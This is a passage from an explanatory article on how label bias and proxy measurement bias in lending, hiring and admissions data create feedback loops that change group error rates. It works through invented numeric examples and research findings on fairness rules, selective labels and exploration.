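# Feedback loops in repeated selection: how biased labels and biased proxy measurements change group disparities over time

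## What are label bias and proxy measurement bias in repeated selection?

In repeated selection, an institution accepts or rejects applicants in successive rounds and updates its selection rule with data from earlier rounds. Banks choose borrowers this way, employers choose staff and universities choose students. The rule is often a statistical model that uses what the institution knows about an applicant to estimate, for example, the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. Much of the data behind that estimate comes from the institution's own past decisions, so an error in the data can affect later decisions. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

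Label bias is an error in recorded outcomes that affects one group more often, or in a different direction, for example when a lender records borrowers from one group as having defaulted although they repaid. Proxy measurement bias is an error in what the institution records about applicants before it decides, such as a credit score that is too low for one group or less reliable for it. Either bias can lead a lender to reject applicants who would have repaid. But the two enter the feedback loop at different points, and a lender that mistakes one for the other may well choose the wrong remedy.

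### One round at a lender

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender that decides on loan applications once a quarter. This section uses a similar lender as its running example. Each applicant has an underlying quality, here the capacity to repay a loan, that nobody can observe directly. The lender instead records features such as income, time in the current job and credit score, and its model uses them to predict the probability of repayment. The lender lends to everyone whose predicted probability is at or above a cut-off, say 70%. Some months later, a clerk records each loan as "repaid" or "defaulted". This entry is the label, which the model learns to predict. The lender adds the new features and labels to its data, retrains the model, and the next quarter begins.

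Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) write this sequence as a chain of functions in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. One function turns the underlying quality θ into the recorded features x, and another turns θ into the recorded outcome y. The model f predicts y from x, giving ŷ = f(x), and the applicant gets the loan if ŷ reaches the cut-off. This notation is useful because it shows that x and y are both imperfect stand-ins for θ, and that either can be wrong without the other. For example, a lender may have accurate credit scores but inaccurate repayment records, or the reverse.

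Every decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the lender approved the loan and whether the applicant would repay it. In the invented example below, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 in each group would repay.

| | Would repay (qualified) | Would default (unqualified) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender accepts** | Correct acceptance: 48 men, 36 women | False positive: 10 men, 6 women |
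| **Lender rejects** | False negative: 12 men, 24 women | Correct rejection: 30 men, 34 women |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the lender accepts, 58% for the men and 42% for the women. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects, which is 20% for the men (12 of 60 qualified men) and 40% for the women (24 of 60). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts, 25% for the men and 15% for the women. A group disparity is the difference between the groups in any of these rates, so here it is 16 percentage points in selection, 20 in FNR and 10 in FPR. The women have a higher FNR but a lower FPR because the lender is stricter with them, so it rejects a larger share of both the qualified and the unqualified women.

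Two common fairness rules use these quantities. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept qualified applicants at the same rate in every group, which means equal FNRs.

All of this assumes that someone knows who is qualified. Lee and colleagues can compute error rates against true repayment instead of the label because they generated the applicants. A real lender sees only the top row of the table, since an applicant without a loan can neither repay nor default. The usual name for this problem is selective labels (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*). Having outcomes only for the people the institution accepted is one reason an error in the data can persist from round to round.

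### Errors in the outcome

*Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates label bias in lending with an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, in which bank clerks are more lenient about repayment deadlines with men than with women. A man and a woman who both pay ten days late can then get different labels, "repaid" for him and "defaulted" for her, although they are equally creditworthy.

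In the invented quarter above, the lender accepted 42 women, of whom 36 (86%) repaid, and 58 men, of whom 48 (83%) repaid. Suppose the clerks wrongly record six of those 36 women as defaulters. The women's recorded repayment rate falls to 71% (30 out of 42), so the next model will train on data that shows women repaying less often than men, when they actually repaid slightly more often.

Hiring has the same problem, with an outcome that is harder to measure objectively. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a company that wants to find good employees and trains a model to predict performance reviews from résumés. Reviews are easy to get, but Fawkes and colleagues point out that they are often discriminatory. For some groups, they track real performance less closely and skew negative. A good worker with a low rating becomes an example of a bad hire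 in the training data. The company tests its model for fairness before using it, but against the same reviews, so passing is weak evidence that the model is fair.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct label bias. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves after she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates women as unsuitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but the model does not change because its training labels are human ratings of candidates and the new ratings come from the same source.

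*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a yes-or-no label and two groups, four numbers describe the error completely: for each group, the probability that a good outcome is recorded as bad and the probability that a bad one is recorded as good. The labels are biased, rather than just noisy, if these probabilities differ between the groups. Social scientists have tended to worry less about errors in outcomes than about errors in predictors. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests this is because people often assume the errors are random, and random errors in an outcome can leave estimates of cause and effect unbiased. That assumption fits many of these outcomes poorly. The paper's example is rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, where the error depends on whom the police arrest.

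Label errors can also favour the advantaged group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) includes the case of a decision maker who labels unqualified members of that group as qualified with some fixed probability. The comparison between the groups would then be wrong even if every label in the other group were right.

### Errors in the features

With proxy measurement bias the outcomes are sound and the description of the applicant is off. The simplest form is a constant shift. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of a lender that measures job stability by the number of days an applicant worked in the past three years. A woman who took six months of maternity leave and went back to the same employer loses roughly 125 working days from her total, though her job is as secure as before. Among women who all took similar leave, everyone's figure sits about the same distance below the truth,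 so their order relative to each other is still right. Only the comparison with everybody else has gone wrong. (Across all women, including those who took no leave, the same practice lowers the average and also scatters the figures, so real cases are seldom as clean as the definition.)

Extra noise is different because the average score can still be correct. Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has twenty past accounts on file and the other has two. A single forgotten bill barely changes the first applicant's credit score but sharply lowers the second's, and a lucky year can raise the second's just as easily. If files with few accounts are common in one group, the lender's scores are less informative for that group.

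One recording practice can make a score both too low and less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues note that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banks, while immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels. Someone who has repaid half a dozen loans within such a community gets no credit for them, so their score is too low and based on little data. Baumann and colleagues similarly model a biased proxy as the true value, minus a shift for one group, plus random noise.

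If a lender's labels are right, it can detect proxy measurement bias in its own data. For example, if its feature understates the women's job stability, the women it accepts will repay more often than expected from their recorded figures. The lender can't detect false labels this way, because it would be checking against those same labels.

### Words that different authors use differently

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Suresh and Guttag and Baumann and colleagues use "measurement bias" for faults in both features and labels, while Adriaensen and colleagues use it only for faults in features. Fawkes and colleagues use the plural, "measurement biases", to include selective labels as well. Before applying a paper's result about measurement bias, it helps to check whether the features or the outcomes were wrong.

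The word "proxy" is even more confusing. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the outcome of interest. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses semester grades as a proxy label for intellectual potential. An error in a proxy label is label bias, and the term "proxy measurement bias" applies only to features. People also use "proxy" for a feature that reveals an applicant's group, as an address can reveal ethnicity. That is a separate problem, because the address may be accurate.

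*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes two sources of label bias: errors in measuring the right quantity, and a gap between the quantity recorded and the one of interest. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are an example of the first. They measure what the doctor wants to know, but with larger errors for patients with darker skin. "Successful student" is an example of the second, because no single measurable outcome captures it. In lending, a clerk who enters a repaid loan as a default makes a measurement error. A bank that defines creditworthiness as never paying late has a gap between what it records and what it wants to know, even if all its records are correct.

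### When the difference is real

Records can be accurate and still show a real difference between groups that past injustice caused, which is called historical bias. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of discrimination in the job market, which can leave one group with lower incomes and more unemployment, so its members may default more often. The recorded incomes and defaults are both correct. Suresh and Guttag stress that historical bias remains even with perfect measurement and sampling, and Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between inaccurate data and accurate data about an unjust world. Both problems can occur together. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, arrest records reflect biased policing, and even a perfect count of crimes would reflect the social conditions behind them, including how the law defines a crime.

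Whether a rejection counts as a mistake depends on whether the recorded gap between groups is real. Suppose the lender had once lent to all 200 applicants, and its books list 60 men and 45 women as having repaid. If the books are right, 45 women were qualified, and a rule that selects exactly those 45 has an FNR of zero for women. If clerks listed as defaulters 15 women who had repaid, the books look the same, but 60 women were qualified and the same rule rejects a quarter of them. Baumann and colleagues simulate both a repayment gap that reflects a real difference in creditworthiness and one created by the recording, and they do the same for scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. They find that the observable statistics look very similar in the two cases, but the remedies that work are quite different.

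The data alone cannot settle which case applies, and the answer depends partly on how one chooses to define the underlying quality. Rateike and colleagues assume that intellectual potential is equally distributed across social groups. Under that assumption, any difference in grades between groups is label bias, and the best admissions policy accepts each group at the same rate. They acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold, depending on what the target is. If the target is how well prepared students are when they arrive, every grade could be correct and the same difference could reflect historical bias. Lending seems easier in this respect because repayment, unlike intellectual potential, is a definite outcome with a due date, although nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

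Even in lending, whether a label is correct can depend on how quality is defined, because the lender helps to produce the outcome. Pagan and colleagues describe a bank that charges applicants a higher interest rate when it thinks they are risky, which makes them more likely to default. Under the definition used here, the label is correct because the default really happened. But if quality means the capacity to repay on the terms that other borrowers get, the label understates it. A woman who defaulted at the high rate but would have repaid at the ordinary one is unqualified under the first definition and qualified under the second, so her group's FNR depends on the definition.

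## What does each bias do to group error rates in a single round?

In a second invented example, which later sections also use, a lender sorts applicants into three bands by credit score. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants with the same makeup: 400 in the high band, of whom 90% would repay; 300 in the middle band, of whom 70% would; and 300 in the low band, of whom 30% would. The lender estimates each band's repayment rate from past loans and accepts everyone in the band if the estimate is at least 60%. For now, we assume its past loans cover all three bands in both groups, so selective labels play no part.

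With accurate records, the lender accepts the high and middle bands. In each group, 660 people would repay (360 + 210 + 90), and the lender rejects the 90 of them in the low band, an FNR of 13.6%. It accepts 130 of the 340 who would default, an FPR of 38.2%. There is no disparity between the groups.

Now suppose clerks recorded a fifth of B's repayers as defaulters, at the same rate in every band. B's estimated repayment rates fall to 72%, 56% and 24%. The middle band is now below 60%, so the lender rejects it and turns away 300 of B's 660 repayers in total. Nothing changes for A, but B's FNR more than triples, to 45.5%. B's FPR drops to 11.8%, because the lender turns away 90 more people who would have defaulted.

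A smaller error might have had no effect, because B's middle band stays at or above the cut-off until clerks misrecord more than one repayer in seven. If they misrecord more than one in three, the high band also falls below 60% and the lender rejects everyone in B. Real scores have many more levels than these three bands, so the damage would normally grow more gradually.

### When the model can tell the groups apart

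Suppose the lender pools the two groups instead of estimating repayment separately for each. In the middle band, its records show 210 repayers from A and 168 from B. That is 378 out of 600, or 63%, so the lender accepts the middle band in both groups. B's FNR returns to 13.6%, even though the labels are just as wrong as before. But if clerks misrecord more than two in seven of B's repayers, the pooled estimate drops below 60%. The lender then rejects the middle band in both groups, so errors in B's records also harm A's applicants.

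Label bias therefore singles out one group only if the model can tell the groups apart. Removing group membership from the data may not prevent this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that other features often encode group membership redundantly, so a model can still infer it.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in real data. Using seven public datasets, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, trained models with no fairness rule, and tested them on data with the original labels. They also trained a model to predict each person's group from the other features. Its score runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction. The table gives the FNR gap between the groups, in percentage points,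 for four of the datasets.

| Dataset and what the model predicts | How well the features reveal the group | Gap, no labels flipped | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH: disease in chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Folktables: employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
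| Compas: no reoffending, white and African-American defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |

In the X-ray data, a false negative is a missed diagnosis. A patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from an X-ray, and flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels raised the gap from 1 point to 9. In Folktables and Compas, where the features predict group membership much less well, even flipping every positive label made no statistically significant difference to the gap. The flips still did harm there, because Ceccon and colleagues found that in both datasets, and in the German credit data, the model also began to miss more qualified people in the advantaged group, as happens with the pooled lender past two in seven.

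The seven datasets differ in many ways besides how well their features reveal the group, so comparing them is suggestive at best. Ceccon and colleagues also removed the most revealing features from Adult and Folktables one at a time, and the effect of flipped labels on the gap shrank as they did.

More surprisingly, they also report that with a fifth of the labels flipped, in six of eight comparisons, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of those differences were smaller than their standard deviations, so this is weak evidence that excluding the group helps, but better evidence that adding more people with bad labels doesn't help.

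### Applicants in the wrong band

In the next example, the labels are accurate again, but the credit bureau places a quarter of B's high-band applicants in the middle band and a quarter of B's middle-band applicants in the low band, regardless of whether they would repay. The 100 people who drop from high to middle still get loans in this round, because the lender accepts the middle band. The 75 who drop from middle to low are denied loans, and on average 52.5 of them would have repaid. B's FNR rises to 21.6% and its FPR falls to 31.6%.

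| Case | B's selection rate | B's FNR | B's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records (and group A throughout) | 70% | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| Label bias, groups estimated separately | 40% | 45.5% | 11.8% |
| Label bias, groups pooled | 70% | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| Proxy measurement bias, separate or pooled | 62.5% | 21.6% | 31.6% |

Label bias has the larger effect in this table partly because of where the numbers happen to fall around 60%. The more general difference is in the last row. With the misplaced applicants included, B's recorded middle band repays at 76% and its recorded low band at 38%, or 73% and 34% when pooled with A. The lender makes the same decisions with either set of figures, because the 75 good prospects are now mixed with 300 poor ones and nothing in the records distinguishes them.

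A constant shift is different because a lender with correct labels and separate estimates for each group can correct it. If every B applicant's score were exactly 20 points too low, the lender would find that B applicants at 640 repay as often as A applicants at 660. It could then set B's cut-off 20 points lower and make no extra mistakes. A pooled lender couldn't do this because it doesn't use group membership. In the earlier case, using group membership let label bias affect the lender's decisions, but here it corrects the shift.

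Extra noise can push selection rates either way. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) compares two groups with the same average quality and the same spread, one of which has noisier scores. If the evaluator applies a bar above the average to the raw scores, it accepts more people from the noisier group, and those it accepts are of lower quality on average. If it first shrinks each score towards the average to allow for the noise, it accepts fewer from that group.

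In an invented example, true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the bar is 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 10 in the other. On raw scores, the evaluator accepts 19% of the first group and 24% of the noisier one. After shrinkage it accepts 13% and 8%, because an applicant from the noisier group now needs a recorded score of 70 to be estimated at 60, while one from the other group needs 62.5. The noisier group has the higher FNR under both methods because more noise gives more good applicants low scores by chance. This is true even on raw scores, where the noisier group has the higher selection rate.

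### A general model of both errors

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh replace the bands with a continuous score x and prove which of these effects hold in general. In each group, α is the share of applicants who would repay, f₁(x) is the distribution of scores among them, and f₀(x) is the distribution among those who would default. The ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) rises with x, so a higher score always means a better chance of repayment. Bayes' rule gives that chance:

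r(x) = α f₁(x) / [α f₁(x) + (1 − α) f₀(x)]

The lender earns u on a repaid loan and loses v on a default. It makes money on average from anyone whose r(x) is above v/(u + v), so it sets its cut-off at the score where r(x) equals that number. In the three-band example, the number is 60% because a default costs one and a half times what a repaid loan earns.

Each bias distorts one of these quantities for group B, and a hat marks the distorted version:

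- Label bias: r̂(x) = β r(x), where β is the share of B's repayers whom the clerks record correctly. In the three-band example, β is 0.8.
- Feature error: f̂₁(x)/f̂₀(x) = β(x) f₁(x)/f₀(x), where β(x) lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as x rises.

Under either formula, B's applicants look less likely to repay at a given score than they are. A lender with no fairness rule therefore raises B's cut-off, leaves A's unchanged, and earns less than it would with accurate data. Liao and Naghizadeh conclude that if B is a small group, the lender loses little from the errors in B's data and so has little reason to pay for fixing them.

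Liao and Naghizadeh give uniformly understated scores as an example of the feature formula, but whether the example fits depends on which scores the lender used to draw its repayment curve. It fits a lender that applies a curve drawn from accurate scores to B's understated ones. A lender that redraws the curve using the understated scores will find a higher repayment rate at each recorded score, as with the 76% in B's recorded middle band.

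### Why some fairness rules survive wrong labels

Suppose the lender must satisfy a fairness rule and checks it against its own data, in which the labels are biased against B. Liao and Naghizadeh show in Proposition 1 that demographic parity and equal opportunity still hold when measured by who would really repay, but false positive rate parity, which requires equal FPRs, does not.

Demographic parity is the easy case because it compares the share of each group that the lender accepts and doesn't use the labels. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) adopts it for the same reason, for data where several unreliable annotators label each item and the correct label is unknown.

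Equal opportunity does use the labels, so it is less obvious that it still holds when they are biased. In the three-band example, B's repayers number 360, 210 and 90 by band. After the clerks' errors, the recorded numbers are 288, 168 and 72. Each band has shrunk by a fifth, so the proportions between them are the same. If the lender accepts the top two bands, it accepts 570 of 660 real repayers and 456 of 528 recorded ones, which is 86.4% in both cases. The recorded FNR is therefore correct (f̂₁ = f₁ in the notation above), even though a fifth of the repayers are missing from the records.

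The missing repayers don't vanish, though. They turn up among the recorded defaulters, and they have better scores than the real ones:

f̂₀(x) = f₀(x) × (1 − α)/(1 − βα) × (1 − βr(x))/(1 − r(x))

The last factor grows with r(x), so false defaulters are most concentrated where scores are high. From the top band down, B has 40, 90 and 210 true defaulters, but 112, 132 and 228 are recorded. If the lender accepts the top two bands in both groups, B's true FPR is 38.2%, the same as A's, but its recorded FPR is 51.7%. A lender that has to equalise FPRs will think it is being too lenient with B. If it keeps A's rule and rejects some of B's middle band at random until B's recorded FPR is also 38.2%, it accepts 52% of that band. This attempt to be fair creates a disparity that wasn't there before, because B's true FPR falls to 25.5% and its true FNR rises from 13.6% to 29.0%.

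A rule that still holds despite label errors gives applicants fairly modest protection. Liao and Naghizadeh show that under all three rules the cut-off rises for both groups as label errors increase, because each rule ties the groups together. Under demographic parity, the lender sets the cut-offs so that the average chance of repayment at them, weighted by group size, equals v/(u + v). In the three-band example, that average for the middle band is 63%, the same as the pooled estimate, so the lender accepts the band in both groups. If clerks misrecord 30% of B's repayers instead of 20%, the average falls to 59.5% and the lender rejects the middle band in both groups. Selection rates are still equal and both FNRs are 45.5%, so the lender satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity, but 420 people who would have repaid lose their loans.

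*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) argues that constraints on a model's predictions cannot address errors in its labels, and cites Blum and Stangl's finding that demographic parity and some other fairness rules can make performance worse for most subgroups. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which guarantees the two groups equal treatment in a stated sense but allows cut-offs that are too high for everyone. Liao and Naghizadeh also cite Blum and Stangl, for a case where equal opportunity improves the accuracy a lender can reach with biased labels. So how much a fairness rule helps depends on the rule, even when the labels are wrong in the same way.

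The two remaining rules also differ in how fast B's cut-off rises. When label errors are small and B's true repayment rate is low enough, it rises faster under demographic parity than under equal opportunity.

The result for equal opportunity depends on the assumption that clerks are equally likely to misrecord a repayer at every score. I expect real label errors to violate this assumption quite often.

 

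In Binns's example, clerks are stricter with women about late payment. People who pay late probably have lower scores on average, so the errors would fall mostly on low-scoring repayers. If clerks recorded half of B's low-band repayers as defaulters and made no other errors, B's recorded FNR would be 7.3% instead of the true 13.6%, and a lender enforcing equal opportunity would tighten its rule for B.

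Baumann and colleagues' simulations, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), support the same conclusion. Their label error lowers one group's recorded outcome instead of flipping labels at random, so it mostly affects borderline cases. Only demographic parity or ignoring group membership corrected for this error. The other fairness constraints, including equal opportunity, failed, and demographic parity worked only because the shift was linear.

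### Errors that favour the advantaged group

In the opposite case, a lender's clerks record each of A's defaulters as a repayer with probability β, so A's apparent chance of repayment becomes r̂(x) = (1 − β) r(x) + β. (Here β is the share of labels that are wrong, the opposite of its meaning above.) This changes the distribution of scores among A's recorded repayers but not among its recorded defaulters. Demographic parity and FPR parity therefore still hold, while equal opportunity in general fails (Liao and Naghizadeh, Proposition 4).

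In the three-band example, suppose clerks record a fifth of A's defaulters as having repaid. A's estimated repayment rates rise to 92%, 76% and 44%, which changes no decisions if the lender has no fairness rule. But 42 of A's defaulters in the low band are now recorded as repayers, and because the lender rejects them, A's recorded FNR is 18.1%, although the true figure is still 13.6%. A lender enforcing equal opportunity would conclude that it was treating A too harshly and would relax its rule for A or tighten it for B, adding to the clerks' favouritism towards A.

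### Tests on credit and census data

Liao and Naghizadeh tested these predictions on three datasets. They added errors to the labels, learned rules from the altered data and applied those rules to the original data. The first dataset contains American FICO credit scores, with repayment rates for black and white borrowers at each score. White borrowers make up 88% of the sample, and 76% of them repay, compared with 34% of black borrowers. A default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns.

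As the errors against black borrowers increased, demographic parity and equal opportunity continued to hold. Under FPR parity, the gap in false positive rates rose from less than 1 percentage point with accurate data to about 4, which is still small. Without any fairness rule, however, the lender rejected every black applicant even at fairly low error rates. This happened because a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender requires a repayment probability of at least 10/11, or 91%. Once more than 9% of a group's repayers are mislabeled, nobody in that group can reach 91% in the lender's estimates, however good their score.

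All the fairness rules prevented this exclusion. With heavy label bias, the lender under FPR parity made more money than the lender with no fairness rule, because it lent to creditworthy black applicants whom the other lender excluded.

The other two datasets are Adult, where the disadvantaged group is women, and the German credit data, where it is people under 30. Liao and Naghizadeh trained a standard classifier under each rule and fitted a straight line relating the size of the violation to the amount of label error. The table shows the slopes. A slope of 0.5 means ten more points of label error widen the gap by about five points. Equalized odds, in the last row, requires both equal FNRs and equal FPRs.

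| Fairness rule | Errors against the disadvantaged group: Adult | German | Errors favouring the advantaged group: Adult | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | −0.015 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.544 | 0.007 |
| FPR parity | 0.059 | 0.187 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.131 | 0.575 | 0.166 |

The results mostly match the theory. Demographic parity barely changes in any column. When errors go against the disadvantaged group, FPR parity deteriorates about three times as fast as equal opportunity in both datasets, though in Adult neither changes much. When errors favour men in Adult, equal opportunity deteriorates badly.

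One exception is in the German data, where equal opportunity should also have failed when the errors favoured people over 30, but did not. Liao and Naghizadeh explain that unqualified people over 30 are only 15% of the dataset, so there were few labels to flip. Before any labels were flipped, the model already accepted 92% and 85% of the qualified people in the two groups, so those rates had little room to rise.

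On these two datasets, classifiers trained under a fairness rule were sometimes more accurate on the original labels than the unconstrained classifier, because the rule kept them from fitting the false labels too closely. All of these tests treat the original labels as true, so if the Adult or German data already contained biased labels, the experiments measured the effect of adding more.

### Why feature errors break more rules

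Label errors of the kind in Proposition 1 don't change the distribution of scores in the whole group or among its qualified members, but errors in the scores themselves usually change both. Proposition 2 shows that equal opportunity still holds if the scores of qualified applicants happen to be correct, and that FPR parity still holds if the scores of unqualified applicants happen to be correct. Otherwise, all three rules generally fail.

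Liao and Naghizadeh illustrated this with 100,000 simulated applicants, 20% of them in group B. Scores averaged 70 for qualified people and 50 for unqualified people, with a standard deviation of 10. In the training data, they lowered the average score of only the qualified members of B. As predicted, FPR parity held, but demographic parity and equal opportunity did not. Equal opportunity was more sensitive than demographic parity to the size of the error, the reverse of the result with label bias. When the error was small, B's cut-off sometimes fell, which never happens with the label errors in Proposition 1.

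A rule learned from biased scores doesn't necessarily hurt the group whose scores were biased. In this simulation, the lender learns from scores that are too low for group B, so it sets B's cut-off too low for the accurate scores it later uses. It therefore accepts a larger share of qualified people from B than from A.

That sequence applies to a lender that has fixed its scores since it collected the training data. Many lenders will instead have the same errors in new applications as in old ones. If their labels are right and cover everyone, they can calculate the true error rates from the recorded scores and enforce any of the three rules, but they lose accuracy. In the three-band example with misplaced applicants, the lender can bring B's FNR back down to 13.6% by accepting 37% of B's recorded low band at random. Most of those people will default, however, and B's FPR rises to 57%, compared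 with 38% for A.

Equalized odds rules out that solution because it also requires equal FPRs. The lender would have to make its decisions about A less accurate until both error rates matched B's. If the lender can't see applicants' groups, even that may be impossible. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) analyses two groups with equal shares of qualified people and a report that is always right about one group and sometimes wrong about the other. It proves that only rules that ignore the report satisfy equalized odds.

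Suppose the lender's rule depends on the report alone, and it accepts a share p of applicants with a good report and a share q of those with a bad one. In the group with accurate reports, it accepts a share p of the qualified applicants. In the other group, some qualified applicants have bad reports, so the share of qualified applicants it accepts lies between p and q. The two groups' shares can be equal only if p equals q, and then the report doesn't affect who gets a loan.

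## How does one round's decision change the data for the next?

The examples so far covered a single round, in which the lender already had outcomes from every band. In later rounds, the lender's own decisions partly determine what data it gets. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five ways this can happen, according to which part of the chain from applicant to model the decision alters.

### Five routes from a decision to later data

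| What the decision changes | Example | Bias it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A university admits few students from one group, and fewer of that group apply the next year | Representation bias |
| People's real attributes | Students prepare better because they want to meet a published admission standard | Historical bias |
| Recorded features | A borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default | Proxy measurement bias |
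| Recorded outcomes | A bank charges a borrower more because it expects a default, which makes a default more likely | Label bias |
| The training data | An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but learns nothing about the people it turned away | Representation bias |

Representation bias means the data contain too few people from some part of the population. Pagan and colleagues use "measurement bias" for both features and outcomes, which the table lists separately.

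A feedback loop can reduce a bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated each route separately on an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommends a video to users whose predicted interest is above 50% and retrains its model on their clicks. In most of the simulations, initial interest averaged 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

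In a simulation of how decisions change who applies, users left if they got no recommendation, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89. When recommendations changed people's real interests, the differences between the two groups grew. When a recommendation made a click 20% more likely and its absence made one 20% less likely, the model's predictions ended up about 0.2 too high for the first group and 0.2 too low for the second.

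Feedback through recorded features had the opposite effect. The groups were equally interested, but the platform's records understated the second group's interest by 0.2. New clicks gradually replaced the bad records, and after 50,000 steps the average error was close to zero. Repayments could correct a credit score in the same way, provided the applicant gets loans and the bureau records the repayments accurately.

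With the training-data route, the model soon predicted the first group's clicks well but took much longer with the second group, because few people in that group got the recommendation that would have produced a click to learn from. Its predictions for the second group improved only because noise in the records happened to push a few members over the cut-off.

One lending decision can change later data through all five routes, and applicants can also respond strategically. Someone who opens several credit lines to look like a better customer changes their recorded features but not their capacity to repay. Pagan and colleagues admit that such behavior is often hard to distinguish from real improvement.

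### Why a wrong rejection lasts

One round's decisions affect the next round's training data because the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. This can leave an old error uncorrected. When the three-band lender makes separate estimates for each group and a fifth of group B's repayers are misrecorded as defaulters, it estimates a 56% repayment rate for B's middle band. It rejects that band, so it gets no new outcomes from it that could correct the estimate.

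Suppose the clerks now stop making mistakes, and the same mix of people applies every round. In the next round, 400 high-band applicants from B get loans and 360 repay. Combined with the old records, which show 288 of 400 repaying, this raises the high band's estimate from 72% to 81%, and another round raises it to 84%. The middle band's estimate stays at 56% because nobody in that band gets a loan. B's FNR stays at 45.5% and A's at 13.6%, so the gap stays at 32 percentage points. Missing outcomes alone don't widen the gap, but they keep it from shrinking, however long ago the clerks stopped making the error that caused it.

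The lender would correct the opposite mistake. If the old records had wrongly shown a 65% repayment rate for B's low band, the lender would have accepted all 300 applicants in it and seen 90 repay. Its combined estimate would have dropped to 47.5% after one round, and it would have stopped lending to that band. So when labels are accurate but selective, the lender corrects errors in an applicant's favour but not errors against them.

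A lender that pools the two groups avoids this problem. Its middle-band estimate is 63%, so it keeps lending to B's middle band and collects correct outcomes from both groups, which raise the estimate to 66.5% a round later. But if the clerks' errors had been frequent enough to push the pooled estimate below 60%, the lender would have stopped lending to the middle band in both groups and collected no new outcomes to correct the estimate.

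Selective labels also distort the tests that might reveal the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

### Lending to a few applicants the rule would reject

The obvious remedy is exploration. Suppose the lender picks 30 of B's middle-band applicants at random each round and lends to them anyway. With accurate labels, 21 of the 30 repay on average. After k rounds, its estimate for the band is

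(168 + 21k) / (300 + 30k)

which goes from 56% to 57.3%, 58.3%, 59.2% and, after four rounds, exactly 60%. The lender then accepts the whole band, and B's FNR returns to 13.6%. Four rounds is only the average case. The lender needs 84 repayments from 120 loans, which is just what it should expect, so close to half the time it would have to wait longer.

Most of the delay comes from the 300 old records. If the lender knew when its clerks had stopped making errors, it could discard those records, and one round of exploration would give an estimate of about 70%. But thirty loans are a small sample. If fewer than 18 of them were repaid, which has roughly a one in twelve chance of happening, the band would still look too risky.

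Exploration is cheaper here than the lender thinks. A default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, so at its estimated repayment rate of 56%, the lender expects 30 exploratory loans to lose as much as three repaid loans earn. The actual repayment rate is 70%, so the 30 loans make a net profit equal to the earnings on 7.5 repaid loans. In the low band, where only 30% actually repay, 30 exploratory loans would lose as much as 22.5 repaid loans earn.

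This depends on the new labels being right. If the clerks keep recording a fifth of repayers as defaulters, only 16.8 of the 21 repayments appear in the records each round. The estimate is then (168 + 16.8k) / (300 + 30k), which is 56% for every k, so more exploration would make the lender more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

Exploration also doesn't help much when the scores are noisy. In the earlier example with misplaced applicants, those recorded in B's low band repay at 38%, so lending to a random sample of them would confirm that rate without showing which ones belonged in a higher band.

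### Why a fixed cut-off can fail to find the best rule

Kilbertus, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues show in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2020) that when outcomes are recorded only for people who were selected, training a model on those outcomes and then deciding by its predictions is suboptimal for both profit and fairness.

A lender may need to make some decisions at random to find the best lending rule, even though that rule involves no randomness. If the lender knew everyone's true chance of repayment, it could do no better than a fixed cut-off.

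The reason is in how the training data arise. Let π(x) be the probability that the current rule accepts someone with features x. The data that the lender collects then follow

P(x, y | accepted) ∝ P(y | x) × π(x) × P(x)

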